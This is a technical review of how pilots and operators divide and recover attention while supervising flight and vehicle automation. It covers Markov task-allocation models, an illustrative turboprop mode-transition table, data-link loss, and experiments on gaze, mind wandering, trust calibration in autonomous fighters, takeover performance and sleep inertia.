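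The model can also estimate how much longer a safer plan takes. One mission takes about 400 time units if the operator accepts an average of 0.75 visits to restricted zones, but at least 1,040 if the aircraft must avoid them completely. *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences* (2021) adapts the model for people who can't state exactly how much delay they would accept for less risk. Feng and colleagues had no data from real operators and describe their numbers as fictional, so their results show how a plan could allow for fatigue but not how much fatigue matters.

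*Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) includes the operator's attention in the model's state. In its example, the operator of a ground robot has low, moderate or high attention, with costs of 1, 5 and 10. The automation can request more attention, less attention or no change. The operator can take control only when attention is high, so the model includes a condition for the handover.

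In a simpler example, a robot arm succeeds with small objects 85% of the time and large ones 50% of the time. A human operator raises these rates to 95% and 75%. When finishing quickly is given most of the weight and saving effort the rest, the best policy is to ask for the operator's attention while a large object remains and let that attention drop once only a small one is left, because the operator improves the success rate more for large objects.

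This kind of model, applied to a pilot, shows why an average re-engagement time is a poor basis for a deadline. Suppose a pilot must move up two levels and has an 80% chance of moving up one level in each ten-second period. The average time is 25 seconds, but about 10% of pilots still wouldn't be ready after 30 seconds. To get that share below 1%, the rule has to allow 50 seconds, twice the average.

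These figures assume the chance stays at 80% however long the pilot has been out of the loop. A basic Markov model treats two minutes on call the same as two hours unless the modeller adds the elapsed time to the state. Wang and Pinto mention a model of people supervising uncrewed vehicles that captures the timing of changes between states. Fu and Topcu acknowledge that their model has a related weakness, because boredom and tiredness don't affect how well the operator performs after taking control.

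### Pilot involvement against a deadline

ALARMS (Alerting and Reasoning Management System) was a NASA-funded project to decide whether the pilot or the automation should deal with a hazard when time is short. In *ALARMS*, Carlin, Schurr and Marecki (2012) identified 60 aircraft subsystems and 20 hazards. Several sensors may react to one hazard, so a probability model first estimates which hazards caused the alerts. A Markov model that includes time then selects a response.

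In this model, the state is the alert level of each hazard, which ranges from normal to needing a response within ten seconds. An action sets how much of the response to each hazard the automation handles. The reward is higher when the pilot deals with the hazard, but the pilot usually takes longer than the automation, and a response that finishes after the deadline gets no reward.

The value of each choice is roughly its reward multiplied by the chance of finishing in time. Suppose a response by the pilot is worth 10 points and takes 8 seconds on average, while one by the automation is worth 6 and takes 2. If these times are exponentially distributed, the pilot is the better choice when more than about 7 seconds remain; otherwise the automation is. If the pilot is busy landing and takes 12 seconds on average, this threshold rises to about 11 seconds.

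The ALARMS demonstration has the same pattern. For a minor weather alert in cruise, the policy assigns the hazard to the pilot until about five seconds before the deadline. With two hazards and little time, it leaves the more important one with the pilot and assigns the other to automation. During landing, when the pilot is modeled as less efficient, the policy turns to automation earlier. This is compatible with the higher attention required on approach, which leaves the pilot with less to spare for a new problem, so automation has to take some of the work.

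The preference for the pilot comes from the rewards the researchers chose. The model also assumes that a hazard will eventually return to normal once the pilot or the automation addresses it, so it leaves out cases where the automation fails to fix the problem. With only four sensors and two hazards, the computer needed 40.5 seconds to find the best policy, about twice the 20-second deadline in the example. Carlin and colleagues would therefore calculate policies before the flight and look them up when needed.

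### A transition table for the turboprop

The table gives rules for the single-pilot turboprop from cruise to landing, including one unplanned change for a sensor fault. The times, conditions and aircraft functions are invented.

| Change | Trigger | Condition | Time allowed | Confirmation | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise to descent: periodic checking to continuous watching | Five minutes before the planned descent | Pilot has checked route, weather and next altitude | 2 minutes | Pilot states active mode and next altitude | Stay at cruise altitude, repeat alert, tell air traffic control |
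| Long level stretch in the descent: continuous watching to periodic checking | Pilot's request | Level flight, no nearby traffic, no change due for five minutes | No limit | Pilot accepts a time for the next check | Remain at continuous watching |
| Descent to final approach: continuous watching, with no other tasks | Three minutes before final approach | Gear and flaps set, approach mode active, low-speed alert working | 1 minute | Pilot states speed, mode and go-around altitude | Do not start the approach; enter a holding pattern |
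| Final approach to landing: continuous watching to hands-on control | Runway in sight | Runway clear, aircraft on path and at the right speed | 10 seconds | Pilot moves the controls and says "I have control" | Automation keeps control and goes around |
| Airspeed sensors disagree in cruise: periodic checking to continuous watching | Readings differ by 10 knots for five seconds | None | 1 minute | Pilot identifies the reading to trust | Hold a known safe pitch and power setting, repeat alert |

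Control passes between the aircraft and the pilot only at landing. Before a planned increase in required attention, the aircraft stays in the less demanding phase until the pilot is ready. Missing the planned descent may annoy a controller and waste fuel, but it is safer than descending through busy airspace with an inattentive pilot.

The transition for a sensor fault has no condition because the need for attention has already risen, whether or not the pilot has finished the paperwork. The fallback must not depend on the failed equipment, since an autopilot that kept responding to a false reading could make the problem worse. Holding a known pitch and power setting gives a roughly predictable speed without using the airspeed readings.

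The approach requires a working low-speed alert because the pilot also has to watch the runway. If the alert fails during the approach, the aircraft should go around. The table would need another row for this, and probably several more for faults at other points.

### Rapid switching and unclear authority

Suppose a rule requires continuous watching whenever another aircraft is within ten miles. If the distance wavers between 9.9 and 10.1 miles, the required level could change every few seconds, and the pilot would soon start ignoring the alerts. Engineers usually solve this with two thresholds. The required level rises at ten miles but can't fall again until the other aircraft has been at least 15 miles away for, say, two minutes. The delay should apply only to the fall, since delaying the rise would leave the pilot too little time.

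Rules that are sensible by themselves can also trigger each other. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose safety system slowed it when it strayed from its path, and whose steering controller turned the wheel more slowly at low speed. On a sharp turn, the car strayed and slowed down, which limited its steering further and could leave it stuttering in the middle of a junction.

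Adding a rule for every such case makes the system harder to check. A simple driving planner might have fewer than five states, but Wongpiromsarn and colleagues estimate that handling the awkward cases could take three interacting sets of more than 20 states each, or over 8,000 combinations. Five pilot tasks with five attention levels each give 3,125 combinations, not counting who controls each task. Designers can reduce the number by changing the attention levels of related tasks together, as in the turboprop table.

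The rules must also specify who may change the attention level when the pilot and automation disagree. A cautious rule would let either one raise the level, but allow it to be lowered only if the pilot agrees and the stated conditions are met. If the pilot refuses a rise, the higher level is still needed, so the fallback should follow. Under this rule, though, frequent false alarms from the automation could keep a pilot watching continuously for hours.

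Control needs a stricter rule, because two controllers can work against each other. Feng and colleagues cite an accident in which the operator of a Global Hawk, a large military drone, commanded it to taxi at 6 knots, but its automated mission plan accelerated it to 155 knots and it ran off the runway. They blame poor coordination between the operator and the automation. During a handover, one party should keep control until the other confirms taking it, as in a two-pilot crew. ALARMS would need a similar rule if it assigned a hazard to the automation just as the pilot had started dealing with that hazard.

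### When the data link fails

Losing the data link can suddenly leave an aircraft without its remote supervisor. The flight still requires the same attention, but the pilot can no longer provide it or exchange alerts and confirmations with the aircraft. The aircraft must therefore already have a fallback plan onboard, such as continuing to a holding point and then landing at a chosen airport, and enough automation to carry it out unsupervised.

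The designer has to decide how long the link can be silent before the system treats it as lost. A two-second dropout hardly matters in cruise if the pilot can safely look away for four minutes, but it is too long on a final approach where the pilot can look away for only one second. The time limit should therefore depend on the current attention level. If the link can't reliably keep dropouts within the limit for an approach, the automation must be able to fly that approach unsupervised, or the operator must not allow the approach.

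A link can also fail in only one direction. If the aircraft's data still arrives but the pilot's commands don't, the pilot can see a fault but can't correct it, and has gone from supervisor to observer in Newman's terms. If commands arrive but data doesn't, the pilot can act but has no current data to act on. The aircraft should treat both cases as a loss of supervision, so it must test the link in both directions.

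When the link comes back, the pilot's understanding of the flight may be out of date, and commands sent before the failure may arrive late. The aircraft should discard those commands and keep following its fallback until the pilot has reviewed its position, mode and remaining fuel. The pilot then resumes supervision as in any other move to a higher attention level, with time to re-engage and a confirmation at the end.

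## Experiments on how pilots divide attention while automation flies

The transition table for the turboprop assumes that a pilot who confirms "continuous watching" will do so. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption by recording where pilots look while automation flies, asking what they are thinking about, and giving them other work to do. The older experiments mostly compare flying by hand with supervising an autopilot. Several newer ones study people supervising automation that can fight another aircraft or search for ships.

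### Where pilots look when the autopilot is on

A pilot flying by hand in cloud looks mainly at the attitude indicator, which shows whether the wings are level and the nose is up or down. With the autopilot on, the share of time the pilot spends looking at it reportedly falls from over 50% to about 20%. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, cites these figures from a 1982 study of the Boeing 757 and 767 by Edwards, Tolin and Jonsen, but doesn't give the number of pilots or how much they varied. His own experiment, which is a better guide, found an even steeper fall.

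Jarvis tested 17 crews from two UK airlines in a full-motion Boeing 737 simulator. They wore eye-tracking glasses and flew busy but normal arrivals into London Heathrow, following a controller's instructions. Each pilot took both roles, pilot flying and pilot monitoring, with the autopilot on and off. The flight director stayed on throughout. The table gives the average time that 32 of the pilots spent looking at two displays during a 375-second stretch of each arrival. (Eye-tracking problems ruled out two captains.)

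| Display | Role | Autopilot off | Autopilot on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Pilot flying | 213 s | 48 s |
| Attitude | Pilot monitoring | 58 s | 40 s |
| Navigation | Pilot flying | 18 s | 52 s |
| Navigation | Pilot monitoring | 36 s | 50 s |

For the pilot flying, attitude viewing fell from 57% of the time when flying by hand to 13% with the autopilot on. A pilot flying by hand needs the attitude display for every correction, while a supervisor needs it only to notice that the autopilot has stopped making them, so the drop isn't necessarily neglect. The arrivals needed the same amount of navigation in both conditions, and Jarvis infers that pilots flying by hand would have liked more time for the navigation display but couldn't spare it.

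More worryingly, Jarvis found that both pilots shifted their attention in the same direction. With the autopilot on, the pilots in the two roles did not differ significantly in how long they looked at either display. Jarvis calls this parallel monitoring, and suggests that in some accidents blamed on inadequate monitoring, both pilots may have been monitoring, but looking in the same place. A second pilot adds much less protection if both look at the map and neither checks the attitude.

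With the autopilot on, the two pilots spent a combined 88 seconds looking at the attitude display. Nobody was looking at it for at least 287 of the 375 seconds, and for longer if their looks overlapped. Whether that is dangerous depends on how long each gap between looks lasted, which these totals don't show. The arrivals included no emergencies, so the experiment doesn't show whether the crews would have missed one.

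Under UK guidance, pilots should monitor the instruments on autopilot as they would when flying by hand. Jarvis considers this unrealistic because the attitude display rarely shows anything that needs action while the autopilot is working, and pilots learn from experience to expect little from it (expectancy and value, in the SEEV model). They would need constant conscious effort to override that habit.

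Where pilots look also depends on which parts of the flying the automation leaves to them. In a NASA study, *Airline pilot scanning behavior during approaches and landing*, Boeing 737 pilots spent 73% of their time looking at the flight director during manual approaches and 50% when the autopilot was steering. They still set the engine power by hand in the autopilot approaches, and their time on airspeed rose from 13% to 23%. In *Preliminary Report on Airline Pilot Scan Patterns During Simulated ILS Approaches*, Spady added turbulence to some approaches by seven pilots and found that it had little effect on their scanning, with or without the autopilot. The sample is small, but the result suggests that pilots may not naturally adjust their scan when conditions get worse.

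### Mind wandering

*A Preliminary Study on the Influence of Automation over Mind Wandering Frequency* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) summarises Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler's research on mind wandering in the cockpit. Casner and Schooler found no significant relationship between the level of automation and how often pilots reported mind wandering. Mind wandering increased when pilots were not interacting with their surroundings and when everything seemed under control. Pilots tended to use the mental capacity that automation freed for unrelated thoughts rather than for planning the flight.

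On this account, automation contributes indirectly, by leaving pilots with nothing to do for periods of the flight. This may also be why Johannsen and Rouse's autopilot users planned more during an aircraft emergency, which gave them something to plan.

Gouraud and colleagues suspected that automation has an effect of its own on attention. They tested six volunteers from ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, in two 45-minute sessions on separate days. In the manual session, the volunteers steered a simulated drone around obstacles by choosing to go left or right. In the other session, automation made the choice, and the volunteers pressed a button to acknowledge each change of course. This kept the number of button presses about the same in both sessions. Every two minutes or so, a second screen showed a question about where their attention had been.

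In the first half of both the manual and the automated session, the median share of answers reporting mind wandering was 40%. In the second half, it stayed at 40% in the manual session but rose to 80% in the automated one. The automation made one error, three-quarters of the way through, and mind wandering dipped slightly afterwards.

The volunteers needed to watch just as closely throughout, since obstacles arrived about every 45 seconds and the error could have occurred at any of them. Their attention still fell after roughly half an hour, which Bainbridge gives as the limit for effective watching. They also rated the automated session as less work than the manual one, with medians of 3 and 7 on a 20-point scale, so a designer who relied on workload ratings would have judged the automated job to be easy. Pressing the acknowledgement button did not keep their minds on the task, so button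 presses may not reliably confirm attention.

The study had six participants steer a dot around a radar screen, so it can't establish how fast an airline pilot's attention fades, and Gouraud and colleagues call it preliminary. But the gap between the two conditions in the second half is large, and the experiment would be worth repeating with pilots and a longer flight.

### Fighter pilots who don't fly the fight

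If automation manoeuvres a fighter during a dogfight, the pilot can manage the rest of the mission but must also check that the automation is flying safely. The pilot has to check often enough to stay safe without neglecting the other work.

Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested an "attention calibration system" meant to help pilots strike this balance. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which was also behind the X-62A flight tests, partly funded the work. The experiment took place in the air during live combat manoeuvres. Autonomous agents appeared to control the aircraft, but their control was simulated. Participants worked on non-flying tasks in the combat scenario, with and without the system, while the researchers measured gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust.

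With the system on, overall task performance and trust rose, and cognitive workload fell. This is promising because a system that demanded more checking could have added work. The live setting is also a strength, because a pilot under real acceleration has more reason than someone at a desk to care what the automation does next, and must make more effort to turn their head to look at a display.

However, the same three changes could appear if pilots checked the autonomy less. They would have more time for their other tasks, feel less busy, and perhaps report more trust. Researchers could separate the two explanations by using gaze and head position to see whether pilots looked at the autonomy when it mattered. A more direct test would be to have the autonomy begin an unsafe action and measure how long pilots took to notice, with and without the system.

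More trust is an improvement only if the pilot trusted the automation too little to begin with. SoarTech, a company that studied pilots' trust in dogfighting automation, works with a definition that makes this clear. Its Glenn Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, takes the definition from Okamura and Yamada. It compares three probabilities:

- **P(auto):** the chance that the automation does the task successfully.
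- **P(man):** the chance that the pilot would do it successfully by hand.
- **P(trust):** the pilot's own estimate of P(auto).

A pilot over-trusts the automation when the success rate they expect from it is higher than their own, but its actual rate is lower than their own. A pilot under-trusts it when the reverse is true. Suppose a pilot would succeed at a task 80% of the time and the automation 70%, but the pilot believes the automation succeeds 90% of the time. The pilot will leave the task to the automation and succeed less often than by doing it manually. A good system for calibrating trust would lower this pilot's trust, but researchers who counted rising trust as success would score that as a failure.

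SoarTech built a virtual-reality cockpit and showed pilots three cues in a head-mounted display. One showed whether the automation classed the aircraft as offensive, neutral or defensive, and which way the fight was going. Another estimated the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. The third warned of the direction and force of the next manoeuvre.

Pilots found the first cue useful, although some wanted it only when they were on the defensive. The estimate of winning was hard to compute, and the manoeuvre warning did not fully work during the evaluation. The automation reassessed the fight several times a second, so the designers had to slow the displays to a speed a person could follow. These were early reactions to a prototype, and pilots who like a cue may not respond to it correctly.

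Trust is difficult to measure during a dogfight because pilots can't fill in a questionnaire until after landing. In an earlier Iowa experiment, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, looked for signs of trust that a computer could measure in real time. In nine live-flight scenarios, nine evaluation pilots managed a mission while monitoring an autonomous agent that controlled their aircraft in a dogfight. The possible signs were how often pilots disengaged the autonomy, how much they cross-checked it, and their mental workload. Cross-checking is ambiguous on its own, because a pilot who stops might trust the autonomy or might be too busy to look. The researchers validated the signs against conventional trust ratings, but left for later work whether a given amount of trust was too much, too little or about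 right.

How much a pilot should check the automation probably changes within a single fight. In *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, a master's thesis supervised by Schnell, Thompson (2022) examined which phases of air combat raise or lower the human pilot's workload while an autonomous pilot flies. Thompson considered factors such as the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions, and the tasks and information given to the pilot. Distance affects how long the pilot has to respond. Two aircraft closing at 300 metres per second would meet in ten seconds from 3 kilometres apart, but in three seconds from 900 metres. A pilot who can safely read a message at the longer distance may not have time to at the shorter one.

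### Supervising an automated pilot on a surveillance mission

Researchers at Georgia Tech have studied people who supervise an aircraft without being trained to fly it. Participants sat in a simulated aircraft cabin and played an intelligence analyst searching for enemy ships among fishing boats and cargo ships, while an automated pilot flew the aircraft. The aircraft took damage if it flew within range of an enemy ship's weapons.

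*Joint Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Mission Collaboration with Autonomous Pilots* (Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, 2024) compared four modes of the automated pilot, each at low and high task load. All 27 participants tried every combination.

| Mode | Who decides the route | Who must avoid enemy weapons | Participants' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | Human | Human | Neutral |
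| Collaborative | Shared; the automation can refuse a waypoint without explaining | Human | Negative |
| Collision avoidance | Human, with the automation adjusting the path | Shared | Clear favourite |
| Search optimisation | Human, with suggestions on request | Human | Neutral |

The results come from questionnaires and interviews, so they show what participants preferred rather than how well they paid attention. Participants wanted to keep authority over the route and get help avoiding danger. They said collision avoidance left them free to plan further ahead. If they did plan ahead, that is a better use of spare attention than the mind wandering in Casner and Schooler's study.

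*Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* (Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper, measured gaze and awareness in the waypoint and collision-avoidance modes. Collision avoidance reduced damage to the aircraft but made missions longer. Participants looked at the control station equally in both modes, but at high task load, 70.3% answered a question about the situation correctly in waypoint mode, compared with 44.4% in collision-avoidance mode. The researchers conclude that operators were less engaged when the automation avoided the threats for them.

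That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. After the waypoint run, participants had to say how many red ships had appeared. After the collision-avoidance run, they had to say which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships. The second question may simply have been harder. The study recruited 28 people, so the difference amounts to only about seven of them. At low task load, awareness did not differ between the modes.

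The failures are more convincing evidence of a problem. In a few high-load runs, the software couldn't find a safe path and gave no warning, and the aircraft flew on into an enemy's range. If participants did not reroute it themselves, it took damage. Someone still had to watch for these failures, even though the automation appeared to have taken over avoiding threats.

Jimenez Cortes, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Tunable Safety Barriers for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Specialized Aviation Missions*, tried making the automation respond to the operator's gaze. Their safety system limits how fast the aircraft may approach danger. In simplified form:

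closing speed ≤ γ × distance to the edge of the danger zone

If γ is 0.1 per second, an aircraft 1,000 metres from the edge may approach it at up to 100 metres per second, and one 200 metres away at up to 20. The aircraft keeps slowing and never crosses the edge, which is safe but slow. In the new version, γ rises gradually while the operator looks at the control station, up to 100 times its lowest value, and falls back when the operator looks away, so the speed limit is strictest when nobody seems to be watching.

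Twenty-one participants, five of them with pilot licences, tried three kinds of automation at two task loads. Missions averaged 229 seconds in waypoint mode, 367 seconds with the fixed limit and 241 seconds with the limit that followed their gaze. Both limits almost eliminated damage. Participants had more work with the gaze-based limit than with the fixed one, but less than in waypoint mode.

The researchers assume that an operator who looks at the station is attentive and has good situation awareness. Their group's earlier experiment casts doubt on this, because correct answers fell there while gaze at the station stayed the same. The 2025 experiment also tested the fixed limit only at the lowest value of γ, so missions might have been nearly as fast with a higher fixed value and no eye tracker. A wrong reading of the operator's gaze does limited harm in this design, because the safety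 system still tries to keep the aircraft out of the danger zone even when it approaches faster than it should.

### Supervising ground and air vehicles

An aircraft might be harder to supervise than a car because it also moves vertically. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, compared the two with 18 students and research staff at Cranfield University. Participants watched an autonomous car or drone for about ten seconds, then heard an alert as up to three other vehicles converged on it. They reported how many vehicles had approached, from where and in what order. Depending on the trial, they relied on screens, a vest that vibrated to show the direction of each hazard, or both.

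After each trial, participants rated their own awareness and workload. The awareness score combines three sets of ratings:

overall awareness = understanding + attention supplied − demand

With screens alone, the average score was 21.3 for the car and 16.0 for the drone. The drone scored lower mainly because participants rated it as more demanding, which reduced its score by 5.6 points. Poorer understanding reduced it by another 2.1, while the extra attention participants gave added 2.4. The drone score rose to 21.5 with the vest, either alone or combined with the screens, and workload did not change significantly. Only the combination of vest and screens significantly improved understanding compared with screens alone.

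The drone scenario had 14 possible hazard positions on three levels and the car scenario had eight on one level, so, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison can't separate the effect of the vehicle type from that of the scene's complexity. They also cite a study in which this kind of self-rating tracked people's confidence more closely than their knowledge. They analyzed the ratings but not whether participants located the hazards correctly, so the vest may have improved awareness or may only have made people feel more aware. An alert announced every hazard, so the experiment tested how people take in a sudden event, not whether they would have noticed it unprompted.

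### Did any study test more than two levels of attention?

None of these experiments set three or more levels of required attention and checked whether people's attention changed to match. Several had three or more conditions, but these varied something else. The four Georgia Tech modes varied who had authority, and in three of them the human alone had to avoid the threats. Wang and colleagues varied the display. *Effects of the Automation Level on Gaze Behavior* used three levels of automation in an Airbus A320 simulator, with the flight director and autothrottle both on, only the flight director on, or both off. Its pilots flew by hand in all three, so they stayed at the hands-on level of the working scale throughout.

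A direct test would keep the aircraft and displays the same and vary how long the pilot has to correct a fault. The three conditions could be the turboprop's response windows of 6, 30 and 300 seconds. Researchers would tell pilots which window applied, introduce occasional faults, and record the longest gaps between looks and the number of missed faults. If pilots looked no more often when they had 30 seconds than when they had 300, a rule that distinguished between those two windows would have little effect on safety.

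### Can gaze show understanding?

Gaze data are most useful for showing what information a pilot lacks. A pilot who hasn't looked at the airspeed for a minute doesn't know the current airspeed, unless another cue or person has supplied it. Mumaw and Billman warn that a recent look doesn't prove the pilot understood the reading.

Where pilots look is somewhat related to how well they monitor. In *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, 19 pilots each faced 15 monitoring challenges in a Boeing 737 simulator. Pilots who succeeded at a challenge looked more at the displays relevant to it and adapted their scan more to the situation. Looking in the right place may have helped them understand the situation, or they may have already understood it and known where to look, and eye-tracking data would be the same in either case.

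Monitoring pilots in the study looked at the primary flight display less with the flight director on than with it off, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Designers should therefore be careful about assuming that a monitoring pilot will look where a display seems likely to draw attention.

Dolan (2026) reports in *New study reveals how gaze behavior differs between pilots* that Stasch, Hilla and Mack could tell the pilot flying from the pilot monitoring by gaze alone. Automation might use gaze to detect when both pilots are scanning as though the other were flying. It would need another check, such as a question about the active mode, to determine whether either pilot understood what they saw.

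### Remedies for drifting attention

A 2019 survey by Cabrall and colleagues groups ways to keep drivers engaged into six areas. The table applies them to aircraft, with examples from these experiments where available.

| Solution area | Example in an aircraft | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the supervisory role | Automation handles threats by itself | Less damage at Georgia Tech, but silent failures still needed a supervisor |
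| Reduce the role | Shorter periods of watching | Minds wandered more in the second half of Gouraud's automated sessions; shorter periods untested there |
| Change how the role feels | Operator keeps authority over the route | Georgia Tech participants preferred it; effect on attention unknown |
| Train, select or reward supervisors | Practice with monitoring challenges | Successful pilots looked at the relevant displays |
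| Support the supervisor's understanding | SoarTech's indicator of how the fight is going | Pilots called it useful |
| Use information about the person, task and surroundings | Smith and Schnell's system; Cranfield's vibrating vest | Better task performance and lower workload; higher self-rated awareness |

The last two areas are attractive because they don't require changes to the rest of the aircraft. A designer can add a cue to an existing cockpit, whereas avoiding the supervisory role requires automation that needs no supervision. But the evidence for cues comes mostly from short trials. The Georgia Tech missions lasted a few minutes and the Cranfield encounters a few seconds. Gouraud's volunteers showed no difference between manual and automated control until the second half of a 45-minute session, so a ten-minute experiment would have missed the problem. A vibration that gets someone's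 attention in the first minute may be much less effective in the third hour, especially after a few false alarms.

Reducing the monitoring role has less direct evidence behind it but addresses the cause better. If attention fades after about half an hour with nothing to do, two pilots can swap roles before then. A single pilot can't, so the designer might give that pilot a regular part of the flying or a planning task connected with the flight. The new task must not keep the pilot's eyes off the instruments for longer than the look-away interval. For two-pilot crews, Jarvis's results suggest instead assigning each pilot different displays so that they don't both leave the same one unwatched.

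Training could help if it teaches pilots which display matters in each situation, something the successful pilots in the monitoring study seemed to know. It is less likely to prevent mind wandering during a quiet cruise, when pilots may know where to look but still be thinking about something else.

Cues also work only for problems that the automation can detect. An attention system that relied on the Georgia Tech software, for example, would not have alerted anyone when that software failed silently.

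## Experiments on changing attention level and taking back control

Gaze recordings can show that a pilot's attention has drifted, but not how long the pilot needs to recover. To find out, researchers simulate an automation failure, return control to the pilot or wake the pilot up, and then measure the pilot's response.

### Deciding what to do after a failure

Much of the laboratory evidence goes back to *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995). In the study, people did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision. When the expert system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system was working.

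Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a change from active to passive thinking. A pilot who works out when to start a descent has to consider the wind, the distance and the height to lose. If the answer is on a screen, the pilot can accept it without considering any of these, and may not realise that a change in the wind has made it wrong. If this explanation is right, telling supervisors to look at the screen more often won't help much, and it would be better to leave them some of the decisions.

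Slow decisions went with low awareness in the experiment, but one may not have caused the other, since both could result from having done less of the task. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined whether intermediate levels of automation could keep people involved. Until then, designers had mostly assigned each task either to the person or to the machine.

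### Taking over a lunar lander

*Pilot Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness During Lunar Landing Mode Transitions* (Hainley et al., 2013) studied handovers in a fixed simulator of Altair, a lunar lander that NASA planned but never flew. After training, each of the 13 participants flew 24 approaches. The autopilot began each approach, and the participant then took over in one of three manual modes, with a flight director showing what to do. On half the approaches, the landing point changed on the way down.

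The manual modes differed in how many control loops participants had to close. Closing a loop means repeatedly comparing a value, such as the lander's pitch, with its target and correcting the difference. Workload rose and situation awareness fell with each additional loop.

These participants lost awareness by taking on more control, which seems to contradict Endsley and Kiris's result, but both results can be true. Doing part of a task keeps a person thinking about it, but just after a takeover the corrections use up attention that the pilot also needs for the fuel and the landing site. Flying by hand likewise left Jarvis's airline pilots little time for the navigation display. A designer might therefore hand back one control loop at a time, for example by letting the pilot steer while automation still controls the engine.

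Johnson, Duda, Sheridan and colleagues (2017) later built a computer model of a person and a lander to explain how visual attention, workload and awareness had changed when participants in a lunar landing experiment took over from the autopilot.

### Waking up to an engine fire

Letting one airline pilot sleep while the other flies alone could require the largest change in attention, from sleep to dealing with an emergency. *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia"* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes a test of this for EASA with five crews in an Airbus A320 simulator. The pilots arrived at three in the morning after about three and a half hours of sleep. Half an hour into the simulated cruise, the first officer put on a sleeping mask and earplugs and slept in the cockpit seat while the captain flew.

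For three of the crews, a controller announced after 67 minutes that the destination airport had closed, so the captain had to wake the first officer. Three minutes later, an engine caught fire. By then, the first officers had been awake for about four minutes, according to sleep recordings from two of the crews. The other two crews completed a two-and-a-half-hour rest period, and the same events happened about an hour after the first officer woke.

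The table gives the average time from the start of the fire to each action.

| Action | First officer awake for about an hour (2 crews) | First officer awake for about 4 minutes (3 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the burning engine to idle | 0.9 min | 0.5 min |
| Press the fire button | 0.9 min | 1.0 min |
| Release the first extinguisher | 1.0 min | 1.2 min |
| Release the second extinguisher | 1.8 min | 2.0 min |
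| Clear the fire warning | 2.3 min | 6.1 min |

The recently woken crews were about as fast as the crews that had finished their rest at everything except clearing the warning, which Fischer and colleagues don't consider urgent. One recently woken crew took 11 minutes to clear it. The other two were only 1.3 minutes slower than the crews that had finished their rest.

These times measure the whole crew, and the captain had been awake throughout. One of the recently woken first officers decided he wasn't fit to act, so the captain did both jobs and checked his own work as well as he could. The averages still include that crew's times. The experiment therefore shows that a crew can put out a fire soon after one pilot wakes up, but it doesn't show that the woken pilot has recovered.

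The conditions may also have made waking up easier. Both first officers whose sleep was recorded woke from light sleep, after an average of 38 minutes asleep. Waking from deep sleep, or in the middle of the night, would probably leave a pilot groggier. Fischer and colleagues mainly measured speed, but they note that sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, generally affects accuracy more. Five crews were too few for statistical tests, so the results are only descriptive.

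### How long before the woken pilot can help

Sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes, according to the research that Rutten and colleagues reviewed for EASA. They advise against letting a pilot fly or take part in decisions immediately after waking. People judge their own sleep inertia poorly and may think they are ready when they aren't, so a woken pilot's answer to "Are you fit to fly?" would be weak evidence that they are.

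A fixed waiting time avoids this problem but is hard to enforce. Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, used a 15-minute wait in an Airbus A350 simulator. The captain left the cockpit to "rest" in a briefing room or at the coffee bar. When the pilot flying called for help, a researcher brought the captain back about two minutes later. The captain then had to wait 15 minutes before acting or joining in any decisions, and so returned to duty about 17 minutes after the call.

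Most participants found this rule difficult to follow, and several called a fixed wait artificial. It seemed especially unrealistic when the captain, who is in charge of the flight, had to wait. Pilots in the A320 study suggested that talking to each other might even help the woken pilot recover sooner.

The time a resting pilot needs to re-engage has a large effect on the time budget for looking away. If re-engagement takes 17 minutes, then in the attention scale's terms the resting pilot is on call only for faults that leave more than 17 minutes to respond. Automation or the pilot flying must handle faults that need a faster response.

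After a rapid decompression at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The resting pilot would have to wake up, realise what was happening and put on an oxygen mask within about 15 seconds, and Rutten and colleagues say it is unclear whether this is feasible. They assume that the aircraft would begin an emergency descent by itself, but even then the pilot flying might be the only one still conscious.

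### Touching the controls and understanding the situation

A pilot can put a hand on the controls long before understanding what the aircraft is doing. The crews in the A320 study reduced the burning engine to idle within a minute. They also had to choose where to land, with the destination closed and bad weather making every option imperfect. This choice is a better test of whether a pilot understands the situation, but Fischer and colleagues didn't analyse it because they had too few crews to draw conclusions about a decision that complex.

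In the A350 study, a pilot who was alone in the cockpit during a passenger's medical emergency picked the wrong airport for a diversion. The crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned and the two went through the facts, options and risks together. Measuring how fast the lone pilot reached for the controls would not have revealed this error.

To help crews work together again after an interrupted rest, Rutten and colleagues want the aircraft to give the returning pilot a summary of what has changed, such as the fuel, the weather and the state of its systems. The pilot could read it while the grogginess wears off, then discuss it with the pilot flying. This should help the returning pilot understand the situation sooner, but nobody has yet measured how much sooner.

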